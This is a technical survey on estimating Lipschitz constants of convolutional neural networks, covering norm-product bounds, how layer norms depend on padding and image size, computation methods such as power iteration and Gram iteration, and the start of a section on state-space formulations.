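# Lipschitz constant estimation for convolutional neural networks and its dependence on image size

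## Lipschitz constants and convolutional networks

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a neural network, it measures sensitivity by limiting how far apart the outputs can be when two images differ slightly. Researchers use it to prove that small disturbances cannot change a classifier's answer, and to study how well networks perform on data outside their training set. Convolutional neural networks, which process an image by sliding a small array of weights across it, need separate treatment because the same weights can act on images of any size.

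Formally, the Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the smallest number $\gamma$ such that

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le \gamma\,\|x-y\| \quad \text{for all inputs } x, y,$$

where the bars denote ordinary Euclidean length. The function $3x$ has constant 3. The function $x^2$ has none on the whole real line, since its slope grows without limit.

Suppose a classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest. The margin $m(x)$ is the winning score minus the runner-up. If $c$ is the winning class, $j$ any other class and $\delta$ a perturbation of the input, then

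$$f_c(x+\delta)-f_j(x+\delta) \;\ge\; m(x)-\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,\|\delta\| ,$$

so the label cannot change while $\|\delta\| < m(x)/(\sqrt{2}\,\gamma)$. The $\sqrt 2$ is there because the difference of two scores can move by up to $\sqrt2$ times the length of the change in the score vector; Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove the version for general norms. With a margin of 2 and a constant of 10, the radius is about 0.14. If the best available upper bound on the constant is 1,000, the guaranteed radius drops to 0.0014, although the network is the same. Loose bounds are valid but they waste most of the guarantee.

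### The layers

Gramlich, Pauli and colleagues (2023), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as 2-D systems*, write a convolutional layer as

$$y(i_1,i_2)=b+\sum_{j_1,j_2=0}^{r}K(j_1,j_2)\,u(i_1-j_1,\;i_2-j_2).$$

Here $u(i_1,i_2)$ is the vector of values at one pixel, with one entry per channel (three for a colour photograph). The kernel $K$ holds one matrix for each of its $(r+1)\times(r+1)$ positions, and each matrix maps a vector of input channels to a vector of output channels. The bias $b$ is a constant vector that cancels in the difference between two outputs, so it does not affect the layer's Lipschitz constant. With stride $s$, the layer computes only every $s$-th output in each direction, which replaces $u(i_1-j_1,i_2-j_2)$ by $u(s\,i_1-j_1,\,s\,i_2-j_2)$.

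Near the border the formula refers to pixels outside the image. Zero padding sets those to zero, and the usual conventions differ in how many of the resulting outputs the layer keeps. Take an image $N$ pixels wide, a kernel $k$ pixels wide and a stride of one:

- No padding keeps only positions where the kernel fits inside the image, and the output is $N-k+1$ pixels wide.
- "Same" padding keeps the width at $N$.
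- Full padding keeps every position where the kernel touches the image at all, which gives $N+k-1$.

For a 28-pixel-wide image and a 5-pixel-wide kernel, the output is 24, 28 or 32 pixels wide, depending on the padding convention. The formula of Gramlich and colleagues, applied to an image surrounded by zeros, corresponds to full padding, which gives the 32-pixel output. The other two conventions crop that output.

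Between convolutions come activation functions, which act on each number separately. The most common is ReLU, $\max(0,z)$. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and its slope between any two points lies in the interval $[0,1]$, a fact that matters a good deal below. Pooling layers shrink the image by replacing each small window with its average or its maximum. Over windows that do not overlap, maximum pooling has constant 1 and averaging over $2\times2$ windows has constant 1/2. (With overlapping windows one pixel can be the maximum of several, and the constant of maximum pooling can exceed 1.)

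Flattening lists all the remaining pixel values in one vector and preserves their norm. A fully connected layer then computes $Wx+b$ with an unrestricted matrix $W$. This matrix has one column per entry of the flattened vector, so the layer works for only one image size, although the convolutional part of the network accepts images of any size.

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) uses a small convolutional network to classify 28-pixel-wide handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. A 5-pixel kernel with stride 2 and no padding reduces the width to 12 pixels, a 3-pixel kernel with stride 2 reduces it to 5, and a second such kernel reduces it to 2. A final 2-pixel kernel leaves a single pixel with ten channels, one score per digit. Because this last convolution covers its whole input at once, it is equivalent to a fully connected layer at this image size.

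### Spectral norms and their product

The spectral norm of a matrix $W$ is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector,

$$\|W\|=\max_{x\neq0}\frac{\|Wx\|}{\|x\|},$$

and it equals the largest singular value of $W$. For a layer $Wx+b$ this is the Lipschitz constant, with no estimation involved. The standard way to compute it is power iteration: start from a random vector, multiply by $W^\top W$, rescale to length one and repeat until the vector settles on the direction that $W$ stretches most. Convolutions are linear maps too, and Scaman and Virmaux carry out the multiplication for them by automatic differentiation, without ever writing down the matrix. Power iteration approaches the norm from below, so anyone who stops it early and wants a guarantee has to allow for the shortfall.

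For a whole network, take two layers $f$ and $g$ in sequence. Applying the definition twice gives

$$\|g(f(x))-g(f(y))\|\le\gamma_g\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le\gamma_g\gamma_f\|x-y\| .$$

The Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of its parts' constants, so a network with activations of constant 1 and linear layers $W_1,\dots,W_L$ has constant at most $\|W_L\|\cdots\|W_1\|$. Scaman and Virmaux trace this bound to a 2014 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues on adversarial examples. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as arguably the most popular bound for large networks, because it takes so little compute. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls it the "trivial bound" and quotes several earlier papers on how loose it is.

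The norm product is loose partly because the directions that successive layers stretch most rarely line up. Let $W_1$ double the first coordinate and halve the second, and let $W_2$ halve the first and double the second. Each has norm 2, so the norm product is 4. But $W_2W_1$ is the identity, and with a ReLU in between the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Composing ten such pairs gives a norm product above a million, while the true constant is still 1. In general, the norm product is exact only if each activation layer maps the most stretched output direction of one matrix to the most sensitive input direction of the next.

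By switching coordinates off, an activation can slightly improve the alignment between the singular vectors of consecutive layers. Scaman and Virmaux show that for two random directions in high dimension, the best alignment any choice of slopes in $[0,1]$ can achieve is $1/\pi$. If the leading singular value of each layer were much larger than the others, a network with five linear layers would therefore have a Lipschitz constant about 100 times smaller than the product of its layers' spectral norms. They present this as the best case for improvement, since the singular vectors of trained layers are not independent and the second singular value is often not negligible.

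The rest of the looseness arises because the derivation above uses only the activations' Lipschitz constant of 1, and not the fact that ReLU's slopes are never negative. For example, $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $|x|$ and has constant 1, but both weight matrices have norm $\sqrt2$, so the norm product is 2. If we replace ReLU with the absolute value, which also has constant 1 but has slopes of both $-1$ and $+1$, the network becomes $2|x|$, whose constant is 2. A bound that doesn't distinguish between the two activations therefore can't be below 2. Semidefinite methods such as LipSDP, which bounds the constant of fully connected networks, are more accurate because they use the fact that ReLU's slopes lie in $[0,1]$.

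Scaman and Virmaux measured the error in Lipschitz estimates for trained networks. Their fully connected networks had two-dimensional inputs, so a grid search over the input plane gave nearly the true constant. For convolutional networks on MNIST, they had only lower bounds, the best of which came from simulated annealing, a randomized search.

| Layers | Fully connected: norm product | Fully connected: grid search | Convolutional: norm product | Convolutional: best lower bound |
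|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 6.56 | 174 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.1 | 790 | 22.2 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.51 | 12,141 | 43.6 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 4.5 million | 107.8 |

On the fully connected networks, the overestimate grows from a factor of 5 at four layers to more than 1,100 at ten. The convolutional gap looks much larger, but weak lower bounds probably account for some of it. On the ten-layer fully connected network, annealing gave a lower bound of only 5.77, while grid search gave 17.1.

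### Why bounds, and how to tell if they are good

A ReLU network is affine on each region of the input space where the same neurons are active, so in principle one could compute the spectral norm of its Jacobian on every region and take the largest, but a network can have too many regions for this to be practical. For example, the network $f(x)=\sum_{r=1}^n \mathrm{ReLU}(a_r^\top x)$ has one hidden layer of $n$ neurons and all output weights equal to one. Its gradient at any point is the sum of the vectors $a_r$ whose neurons are active there, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest length among the sums of all $2^n$ subsets of the $a_r$.

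Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard for networks with two linear layers and a ReLU between them, so no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the size of the network unless P equals NP. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, showed that the problem stays hard even for the simple network just described. Exact computation is feasible when the input has a small fixed dimension, but they also proved, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that the exponent in the running time has to grow with that dimension, which is in the thousands for images.

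Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard in general. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, ruled out good polynomial-time approximations when distances are measured by the sum or the maximum of the coordinates instead of the Euclidean length. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), approximating the constant within any factor is NP-hard for three-layer ReLU networks, including under the Euclidean norm.

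All of this also applies to convolutional networks, because a fully connected layer is a special case of a convolutional layer. On a single-pixel image, a one-pixel kernel is a weight matrix acting on the channels. The same holds for larger images, because a network whose kernels are all one pixel in size applies the same fully connected network to each pixel separately. Its Lipschitz constant on an image of any size therefore equals that of the fully connected network.

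Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is hard in the worst case, but exact methods exist. *ExLipBaB* (2026) computes the constant of piecewise linear networks by branch and bound, which splits the input space into smaller and smaller parts and discards those that cannot contain the maximum. It can be stopped at any time and still gives guaranteed upper and lower bounds. For networks too large for this method, the practical aim is a reasonably tight upper bound that takes little compute. An upper bound is needed because, if the value used in the margin formula is too small, the resulting radius might not be valid.

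Lower bounds are still useful for checking how loose an upper bound might be. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of its Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives) over the input space, so the Jacobian's norm at any single input is a lower bound. If a method gives an upper bound of 50 and the Jacobian has norm 40 at some input, no better method can lower the bound by more than a fifth. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) computed a lower bound by taking the largest Jacobian norm over the training images. For ResNet50, a deep image classifier, the norm product exceeded this lower bound by about 40 orders of magnitude.

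Such a gap could come from a poor lower bound, so Khromov and Singh looked for evidence of which bound was loose. They trained a classifier on points in a square, which they could sample densely with a million inputs. The lower bound was 135.8 on the training data and 144.2 on the dense sample, while the upper bound from the norm product was 389.1. On ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, they mixed the thousand images with the largest Jacobian norms and found that the distribution of norms shifted by less than a factor of two. These results are good evidence about inputs near the data but weaker evidence about the global constant, which also covers inputs that look nothing like a photograph.

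### Linear matrix inequalities

Most of the tighter upper bounds on Lipschitz constants come from semidefinite programming. A symmetric matrix $M$ is positive semidefinite, written $M\succeq0$, if it has no negative eigenvalue, or equivalently, if $z^\top Mz\ge0$ for every vector $z$. A linear matrix inequality (LMI) is the constraint that a matrix whose entries depend linearly on some unknowns is positive semidefinite. A semidefinite program (SDP) minimizes a linear function of the unknowns subject to such inequalities.

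The smallest useful example is the one-weight layer $y=wx$. Look for the smallest $\rho$ with

$$\begin{pmatrix}\rho & w\\ w & 1\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

For a vector with entries $a$ and $b$, the quadratic form is $\rho a^2+2wab+b^2=(b+wa)^2+(\rho-w^2)a^2$. It is nonnegative for all $a$ and $b$ exactly when $\rho\ge w^2$. The program therefore returns $\rho=w^2$, and $\sqrt\rho=|w|$ is the Lipschitz constant of the layer. If $w=3$, the matrix has eigenvalues 0 and 10 at $\rho=9$, but at $\rho=8$ its determinant is $-1$, so one eigenvalue is negative. For a full weight matrix $W$, the same construction has $\rho I$ and $I$ on the diagonal and $W$ and $W^\top$ off it, and yields $\rho=\|W\|^2$.

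The norm of one layer can be found without an SDP, but an SDP can also include unknowns that encode what an activation function is able to do. The problem remains convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a local minimum. Any $\rho$ that satisfies the inequality gives a valid bound, even if it is not the smallest. However, computing time rises steeply with the size of the matrices.

### A kernel without an image size

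When a convolution is written as a matrix, the computation needed to estimate a Lipschitz constant depends on the image size. A $3\times3$ kernel with 64 input and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights regardless of image size. But the matrix that performs the same convolution with "same" padding has 65,536 rows and columns for a $32\times32$ image, and about 3.2 million rows and columns for a $224\times224$ image. Nearly all its entries are zero, and the rest repeat the same weights. Gramlich and colleagues call this representation very inefficient for large inputs, and it also ties any bound computed from it to one image size.

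They instead place the image in an unbounded grid of zeros, treat the network as a map between signals on that grid, and look for a single Lipschitz bound $\gamma$ that holds for every signal of finite energy, and hence for images of every height and width. Whether this bound is much looser than one for a fixed image size depends on how much, if at all, the Lipschitz constant itself changes with image size, which is not immediately clear from the kernel alone.

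## How the norm of one convolutional layer changes with image size

The Lipschitz constant of a convolutional layer depends on the size of the image, but usually only slightly. Under zero padding, it rises towards a limit that depends only on the kernel, and it is typically within one percent of that limit once the image is much wider than the kernel. *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization* (Runkel, Etmann and colleagues, 2021) points out that one kernel defines different linear maps at different resolutions and strides. The Lipschitz constant of each map is the spectral norm of its unrolled matrix, the large sparse matrix that performs the map.

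### The unrolled matrix

The one-dimensional filter $[1,-1]$ subtracts from each pixel the one before it, so $y(i)=u(i)-u(i-1)$. With full padding, it produces four outputs from three pixels, and its unrolled matrix is $T$ below. The matrix $C$ applies the same filter to four pixels with circular padding, which joins the last pixel to the first.

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\-1&1&0\\0&-1&1\\0&0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&-1\\-1&1&0&0\\0&-1&1&0\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

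The matrix $T$ is Toeplitz because its entries are constant along each diagonal. The matrix $C$ is both Toeplitz and circulant because each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front.

For a two-dimensional image, the matrix has this pattern at two levels. It consists of blocks, one for each pair of an output row and an input row of the image. The blocks repeat along diagonals, and so do the entries inside each block. With several channels, each entry is itself one of the kernel's small matrices $K(j_1,j_2)$. Yi (2020), in *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers*, proves that sorting the matrix's rows and columns by channel first and pixel second leaves the singular values unchanged.

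### Zero padding and the frequency response

Under zero padding, enlarging the image never lowers the layer's norm and may raise it. If the 28-pixel-wide image that the layer amplifies most is extended with zeros to a width of 32 pixels, its length as a vector stays the same. The layer still produces every output it produced before, and perhaps a few more at the edges that cropping had removed, so it amplifies the extended image at least as much. It may amplify some other 32-pixel-wide image even more.

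To see where the rise stops, feed the layer a wave $v\,e^{\mathrm{i}(\omega_1 i_1+\omega_2 i_2)}$, where $\mathrm{i}$ is the imaginary unit and $v$ is a vector with one entry per channel. Shifting a wave only multiplies it by a constant, so the output is the same wave with $v$ replaced by $F(\omega_1,\omega_2)\,v$, where

$$F(\omega_1,\omega_2)=\sum_{j_1,j_2}K(j_1,j_2)\,e^{-\mathrm{i}(j_1\omega_1+j_2\omega_2)} .$$

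This matrix is the layer's frequency response. It has one row per output channel and one column per input channel, whatever the size of the image. An image surrounded by zeros is a superposition of such waves, and by Parseval's theorem its squared length is the average of the squared lengths of its wave components. No component grows by a factor of more than $\|F\|$ at its frequency, so for an image $n$ pixels wide

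$$\|T_n\|\le\max_{\omega_1,\omega_2}\|F(\omega_1,\omega_2)\| .$$

Yi proves this inequality for layers with any number of channels. *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory* (Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues, 2020) independently proves it for one channel and derives a looser version for multiple channels.

The layer's norm converges to the right-hand side as the image size $n$ grows. If the most amplified wave is cut off at the edges of a large image, the layer still multiplies it by the full factor everywhere except near the border, and the border's share of the pixels shrinks as $1/n$. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) obtains the same limit from the Grenander–Szegő theorem, a classical result on large Toeplitz matrices. The maximum of the frequency response is therefore the smallest bound on a single layer's norm that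 holds at every image size.

For $[1,-1]$ the frequency response is $1-e^{-\mathrm{i}\omega}$, with magnitude $2|\sin(\omega/2)|$. It reaches its maximum of 2 at $\omega=\pi$, where the pixels alternate between $+1$ and $-1$ and every difference is twice as large as a pixel. On $n$ pixels with full padding, $T_n^\top T_n$ has 2 on its diagonal and $-1$ next to it. The eigenvalues of that matrix are $2-2\cos(j\pi/(n+1))$ for $j=1,\dots,n$, and the largest of them gives

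$$\|T_n\|=2\cos\frac{\pi}{2(n+1)}\;\approx\;2-\frac{\pi^2}{4(n+1)^2} .$$

Doubling the width cuts the shortfall to about a quarter. The image that attains the norm is the alternating pattern faded out towards both ends, $u(i)=(-1)^i\sin(\pi i/(n+1))$. The fading keeps the loss at the edges small, since the first and last outputs each involve only one pixel. (A state-space model of the same filter gives the limit 2 directly, without any sequence of growing matrices.)

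Cropping lowers the norm slightly, to $2\cos(\pi/(2n+1))$ with "same" padding and $2\cos(\pi/(2n))$ with no padding. In two dimensions, the outer product of the filter with itself is the kernel with rows $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. This kernel takes differences along the rows and then along the columns, so its norms are the squares of the one-dimensional norms and approach 4 as $n$ grows.

| Width $n$ | No padding | "Same" | Full | Circular | Two-dimensional, full |
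|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.732 | 1.802 | 1.848 | 1.732 | 3.414 |
| 4 | 1.848 | 1.879 | 1.902 | 2 | 3.618 |
| 7 | 1.950 | 1.956 | 1.962 | 1.950 | 3.848 |
| 8 | 1.962 | 1.966 | 1.970 | 2 | 3.879 |
| 28 | 1.997 | 1.997 | 1.997 | 2 | 3.988 |
| 224 | 1.99995 | 1.99995 | 1.99995 | 2 | 3.9998 |
| limit | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Araujo and colleagues measured the same kind of convergence on a kernel made of six stacked $3\times3$ filters. They computed the exact norm at increasing image sizes and subtracted it from the frequency-response bound. The difference was 0.012 for an image 50 pixels wide and less than 0.0004 at 224 pixels, the usual width of ImageNet training images.

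### Circular padding

On a ring of $n$ pixels, a wave fits only if its frequency is a multiple of $2\pi/n$, since otherwise it doesn't match up with itself after one lap. A square image leaves $n^2$ possible frequencies, and the layer acts on each of them separately. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2018) uses this to find all the singular values of a circular layer. With one channel they are the magnitudes of the kernel's two-dimensional Fourier transform. With several, they are the singular values of $F$ at the $n^2$ grid frequencies, and the norm is

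$$\|C_n\|=\max_{0\le a,b<n}\left\|F\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{n},\tfrac{2\pi b}{n}\right)\right\| .$$

This norm can't exceed the maximum over all frequencies either, but it doesn't always increase with $n$. The filter $[1,-1]$ has its largest gain at frequency $\pi$. When $n$ is even, $\pi$ lies on the grid and the norm is exactly 2. When $n$ is odd, the nearest grid frequency is $\pi-\pi/n$ and the norm is $2\cos(\pi/(2n))$. For $n=3$, 4, 5 and 6, the norm is 1.732, 2, 1.902 and 2. Doubling $n$ never lowers the norm, because the finer grid contains the coarser one.

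At odd widths, the circular norm of this filter is below the zero-padded one: 1.732 at three pixels, against 1.802 with "same" padding. The circular norm is easier to compute, but it is therefore not a valid upper bound for a zero-padded layer of the same size. Runkel and colleagues use a larger ring instead. For single-channel filters of odd width $k$ and "same" padding, they prove that the zero-padded norm on $n$ pixels is at most the circular norm on $n+k-1$ pixels, with no correction factor. This holds because deleting rows or columns can't raise a spectral norm. In the matrices above, for example, deleting the last column of $C$ leaves $T$. For $[1,-1]$ with full padding and an even number of pixels, the two norms are equal, as with 1.902 for both four zero-padded pixels and a ring of five. The deletion argument also works with several channels.

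Some kernels have a circular norm that doesn't depend on image size. A single-channel kernel with only positive entries amplifies the constant image most, and that image's frequency, zero, is on the grid for every size. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves that the circular norm is then the sum of the entries. With zero padding, the norm of such kernels still depends on size. For example, the filter $[1,1]$ has the same zero-padded norm as $[1,-1]$ at every size, because flipping the sign of every other pixel turns one filter into the other.

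### Ways to compute or bound the norm

| Method | Padding | Depends on image size | Work | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration | any | yes | two convolutions of the full image per step | approaches from below |
| Fourier transform and singular values | circular | yes | singular values of $n^2$ channel matrices | exact |
| Gram iteration at each frequency | circular | yes | a few matrix products at $n^2$ frequencies | upper bound |
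| Gram iteration on the kernel | zero | no | convolutions of a growing kernel | upper bound |
| Reshaping the kernel | both | no | norms of a few small matrices | upper bound if those norms are exact |
| Grid search per output channel | both | no | evaluations at a fixed number of frequencies | upper bound with a correction factor |

Power iteration is the only one of these methods that handles every padding and stride at the true image size, but it slows training. Runkel and colleagues note that it multiplies the time of a training step by almost the number of iterations. Starting from the previous training step's vector saves iterations, but that vector is as large as the layer's input, so storing it can take too much memory for three-dimensional medical scans. Convergence is also slow when the two largest singular values are close together. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in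 *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, found that on 100 random matrices of size $2000\times1000$, power iteration's estimate was on average still 3.3% too low after 10 steps and 0.14% too low after 100.

The Fourier method is exact for circular padding, but it requires $n^2$ singular value decompositions. In the same paper, it took 18 seconds for the first layer of ResNet18 and about three minutes for all the layers together.

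Delattre and colleagues sped this up by replacing the decomposition with Gram iteration. Starting from $W^{(1)}=W$, each step multiplies the current matrix by its own conjugate transpose, $W^{(t+1)}=W^{(t)*}W^{(t)}$. From the second step on, every step squares the singular values again, so the largest soon dwarfs the others. The Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries) then gives an upper bound at every step:

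$$\|W\|\;\le\;\|W^{(t)}\|_F^{\,2^{1-t}}=\Big(\sum_j\sigma_j^{\,2^t}\Big)^{2^{-t}} .$$

For a matrix with singular values 2 and 1, the bounds at $t=1,2,3$ are 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001. On the random matrices, ten iterations left a relative error below 1 in 100,000. The entries grow so fast that the software has to rescale the matrix at each step and undo the rescaling at the end. For ResNet18, the method took 0.04 seconds to process all $n^2$ frequencies in parallel on a graphics processor, and it gave nearly the same values as the Fourier method.

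*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) describes a later version that works on the kernel itself. Away from the borders, multiplying an unrolled matrix by its transpose amounts to convolving the kernel with its own mirror image. The method repeats this step a few times, adds up the absolute values of the resulting kernel for each input channel, and takes the appropriate root of the largest sum. Each step widens the kernel from $k$ to $2k-1$, but the computation doesn't use the image size. For $[1,-1]$, one step gives $[-1,2,-1]$, whose absolute values sum to 4, and the square root is 2.

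Further steps leave that value at 2, which is the correct norm for unbounded images, but the norm for four pixels is 1.902. The estimate converges to the maximum of the frequency response. Delattre and colleagues describe it as converging to the zero-padded norm, but that norm depends on $n$ and the estimate is computed without $n$. This independence from $n$ is an advantage for someone who wants one bound for all image sizes.

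Reshaping is cheaper still. *Fantastic Four* (2019) flattens a kernel of height $h$ and width $w$ into an ordinary matrix in four different ways. In one of them, $S$ consists of the blocks $K(j_1,j_2)$ laid out in a $w\times h$ grid, and the frequency response is a row of $w$ complex phases times $S$ times a column of $h$ phases. Each phase has magnitude one, so the two vectors have lengths $\sqrt w$ and $\sqrt h$, and

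$$\|F(\omega_1,\omega_2)\|\le\sqrt{hw}\,\|S\| .$$

The same factor applies to the other three matrices, and the method takes the smallest of the four bounds. For $[1,-1]$ it gives $\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2=2$, which is exact. For $[1,0,-1]$, whose frequency response also peaks at 2, it gives $\sqrt3\cdot\sqrt2\approx2.45$, because the factor includes the middle position even though the filter is zero there. The original proof covers circular padding. Yi extends two of the four bounds to zero padding by deriving them directly from the frequency response, and the same reasoning covers the other two. He also bounds the norm by the sum of the norms of all the $K(j_1,j_2)$. On his ResNet-18 layers, this bound took less than a tenth of the time to compute and was somewhat looser for most layers.

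*Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) tightens the reshaping bound by keeping the kernel as a four-dimensional array. It replaces $\|S\|$ with the largest value obtained by multiplying the array by four unit vectors, one each for the rows, columns, input channels and output channels. The flattened matrices also allow vectors that mix channels with positions. Waves never mix them, so excluding these vectors keeps the bound valid and never makes it looser. The new bound also holds for zero padding and still does not depend on image size.

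Araujo and colleagues search a fixed grid for the maximum frequency response of each output channel, then combine these maxima as if they all occurred at the same frequency. The resulting bound works well when there is only one input or one output channel, but can be very loose otherwise. For example, a layer that copies $c$ channels unchanged has norm 1, but the bound is $\sqrt c$.

### From one size or padding to another

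A grid search can miss a peak between grid points, so a guaranteed bound needs a limit on how high such a peak can be. The entries of $F$ are trigonometric polynomials, finite sums of waves in the two frequencies. Pfister and Bresler (2018), in *Bounding Multivariate Trigonometric Polynomials with Applications to Filter Bank Design*, consider a polynomial of degree at most $m$ in each of $d$ frequencies, sampled at $N\ge 2m+1$ equally spaced points per axis. They prove that

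$$\max_{\omega}|p(\omega)|\le(1-\alpha)^{-d/2}\max_{\text{grid}}|p|,\qquad \alpha=\frac{2m}{N} .$$

For images, $d=2$ and the factor is $1/(1-\alpha)$. Araujo and colleagues use $3\times3$ kernels, for which $m=1$, and ten points per axis, so $\alpha=0.2$ and the factor is 1.25. Their measured values average 1 to 2% below the true norm, so they seem to have reported the grid maximum without the factor.

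The 2024 paper by Delattre and colleagues combines this result with Gram iteration. Let $D_{a,b}$ be the frequency response at the points of an $n_0\times n_0$ grid, with $n_0\le n$, and let $D^{(t)}_{a,b}$ be its $t$-th Gram iterate. For stride 1 and a $k\times k$ kernel, their first theorem bounds the circular norm at size $n$ by a calculation at the smaller size:

$$\|C_n\|\le\Big(\frac1{1-\alpha}\Big)^{2^{-t}}\max_{a,b}\big\|D^{(t)}_{a,b}\big\|_F^{\,2^{1-t}} .$$

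Their second theorem states that the same expression, with $n_0=n$, bounds the zero-padded norm $\|T_n\|$. Both proofs bound the maximum of the frequency response, so the expression bounds the norm for every image size and either padding.

The printed statements set $\alpha=2^t\lfloor k/2\rfloor/n_0$ and require $n_0\ge2^t\lfloor k/2\rfloor+1$. That $\alpha$ is too small by a factor of two. The squared Frobenius norm of the $t$-th iterate is a polynomial of degree up to $2^t\lfloor k/2\rfloor$, and Pfister and Bresler's $\alpha$ is twice the degree divided by the number of points. The correct values are

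$$\alpha=\frac{2^{t+1}\lfloor k/2\rfloor}{n_0},\qquad n_0\ge2^{t+1}\lfloor k/2\rfloor+1 .$$

The difference matters for the kernel $K=uu^\top$ with $u=(-\tfrac23,\tfrac13,-\tfrac23)$. On a $3\times3$ ring its circular norm is 1, because the response along each axis has magnitude 1 at all three grid frequencies. At $\omega=\pi$, which lies between those frequencies, the response has magnitude $5/3$. Every even-sized grid includes $\omega=\pi$, so the norm on even-sized images is $25/9\approx2.78$. With $t=1$ and $n_0=3$, the first theorem as printed gives an upper bound of $\sqrt3\approx1.73$, which is below that norm. The corrected condition excludes this case because it requires at least five grid points per axis.

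The correction is small in ordinary use. For a $3\times3$ kernel with $t=5$ and a $100\times100$ grid, it raises the factor from the printed 1.01 to 1.03.

The sampling theorem also gives a simpler link between the circular norm and the limit. Fix unit vectors $p$ and $q$ and consider the number $p^*F(\omega)q$. Once the kernel is centred, which changes only phases, this is a polynomial of degree at most $\lfloor k/2\rfloor$. Choosing $p$ and $q$ as the leading singular vectors at the worst frequency gives

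$$\max_\omega\|F(\omega)\|\le\frac{\|C_n\|}{1-2\lfloor k/2\rfloor/n}\qquad\text{for } n\ge2\lfloor k/2\rfloor+1 .$$

For a $3\times3$ kernel, whatever the weights, the circular norm at 224 pixels is within 0.9% of the limit. The limit is at most 1.08 times the circular norm at 28 pixels and at most 1.4 times the circular norm at 7 pixels.

This inequality casts doubt on a result from Araujo and colleagues, who report that the Fourier method gave, on average, only 43% of the true zero-padded norm for single-channel $3\times3$ kernels from a trained model. On any image at least four pixels wide, the circular norm must be at least half the zero-padded norm, so the low figure is probably due to a problem with the implementation rather than to circular padding.

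### The gap between paddings on ResNet18

Delattre and colleagues (2023) compared the two paddings on all 20 convolutional layers of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They used 100 steps of power iteration for zero padding and the Fourier method for circular padding. The table lists some of the layers and gives each kernel's shape as output channels, input channels, height and width.

| Kernel | Zero padding | Circular | Reshaping | Grid per output channel |
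|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 3 × 7 × 7 | 15.91 | 15.91 | 28.89 | 22.25 |
| 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 (first) | 6.00 | 6.00 | 9.32 | 17.59 |
| 128 × 128 × 3 × 3 (second) | 4.41 | 4.39 | 6.78 | 21.93 |
| 512 × 256 × 3 × 3 | 9.92 | 9.99 | 11 | 46.24 |
| 512 × 256 × 1 × 1 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.03 | 11.87 |
| 512 × 512 × 3 × 3 (last) | 7.43 | 7.48 | 7.6 | 57.33 |

The largest gap between paddings is about 0.7%, for the $512\times256$ layer with a $3\times3$ kernel. All four gaps above 0.5% are in the last stage of the network, where the image is smallest. This fits the theory, since border pixels make up a larger share of a small image. Delattre and colleagues also found, on random kernels, that the gap increases with kernel size and decreases with image size.

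In the second $128\times128$ layer, the circular norm is smaller than the zero-padded norm. More steps of power iteration could only raise the zero-padded value and widen the gap, so the worst frequency probably falls between grid points. The reshaping value of 2.03 for the $1\times1$ kernel is too low for a different reason. The reshaping bound is exact for such a kernel, but the software used power iteration for the small matrix as well, which gave an underestimate.

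Small errors in each layer's norm compound across a network. Delattre and colleagues combined the layer norms from each method into a bound for all of ResNet18, then divided it by the bound from zero-padded power iteration. The ratio was 1.47 with circular norms, 88 with the reshaping method and 30 billion with the grid search per output channel.

The ratio of 1.47 is too large to come from padding alone, because the measured layer gaps multiply out to only about 3%. Stride may explain it. The matrix of a strided layer is the unstrided matrix with rows deleted, so the unstrided norm is still a valid upper bound, but Runkel and colleagues warn that it can be loose. For example, the filter $[1,-1]$ with stride 2 takes differences of separate pairs of pixels. Its norm is $\sqrt2$ on any image that contains such a pair, while the bound from its unstrided frequency response is 2. ResNet18 has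 several strided convolutions. VGG16, whose convolutions all have stride 1, had a ratio of only 1.14.

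## Writing a convolution as a two-dimensional dynamical system

A computer can evaluate a convolution one pixel at a time if it carries forward a few numbers about the pixels it has already processed. Control engineers call these numbers the state and the procedure a dynamical system. The number of values in the state depends on the kernel size and the number of channels but not on the image size, so a bound derived from the state equations holds for images of any size.

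### One dimension

For the filter $[1,-1]$, the state only has to store the previous pixel. With $x(i)=u(i-1)$,

$$x(i+1)=u(i),\qquad y(i)=-x(i)+u(i),\qquad x(0)=0 .$$

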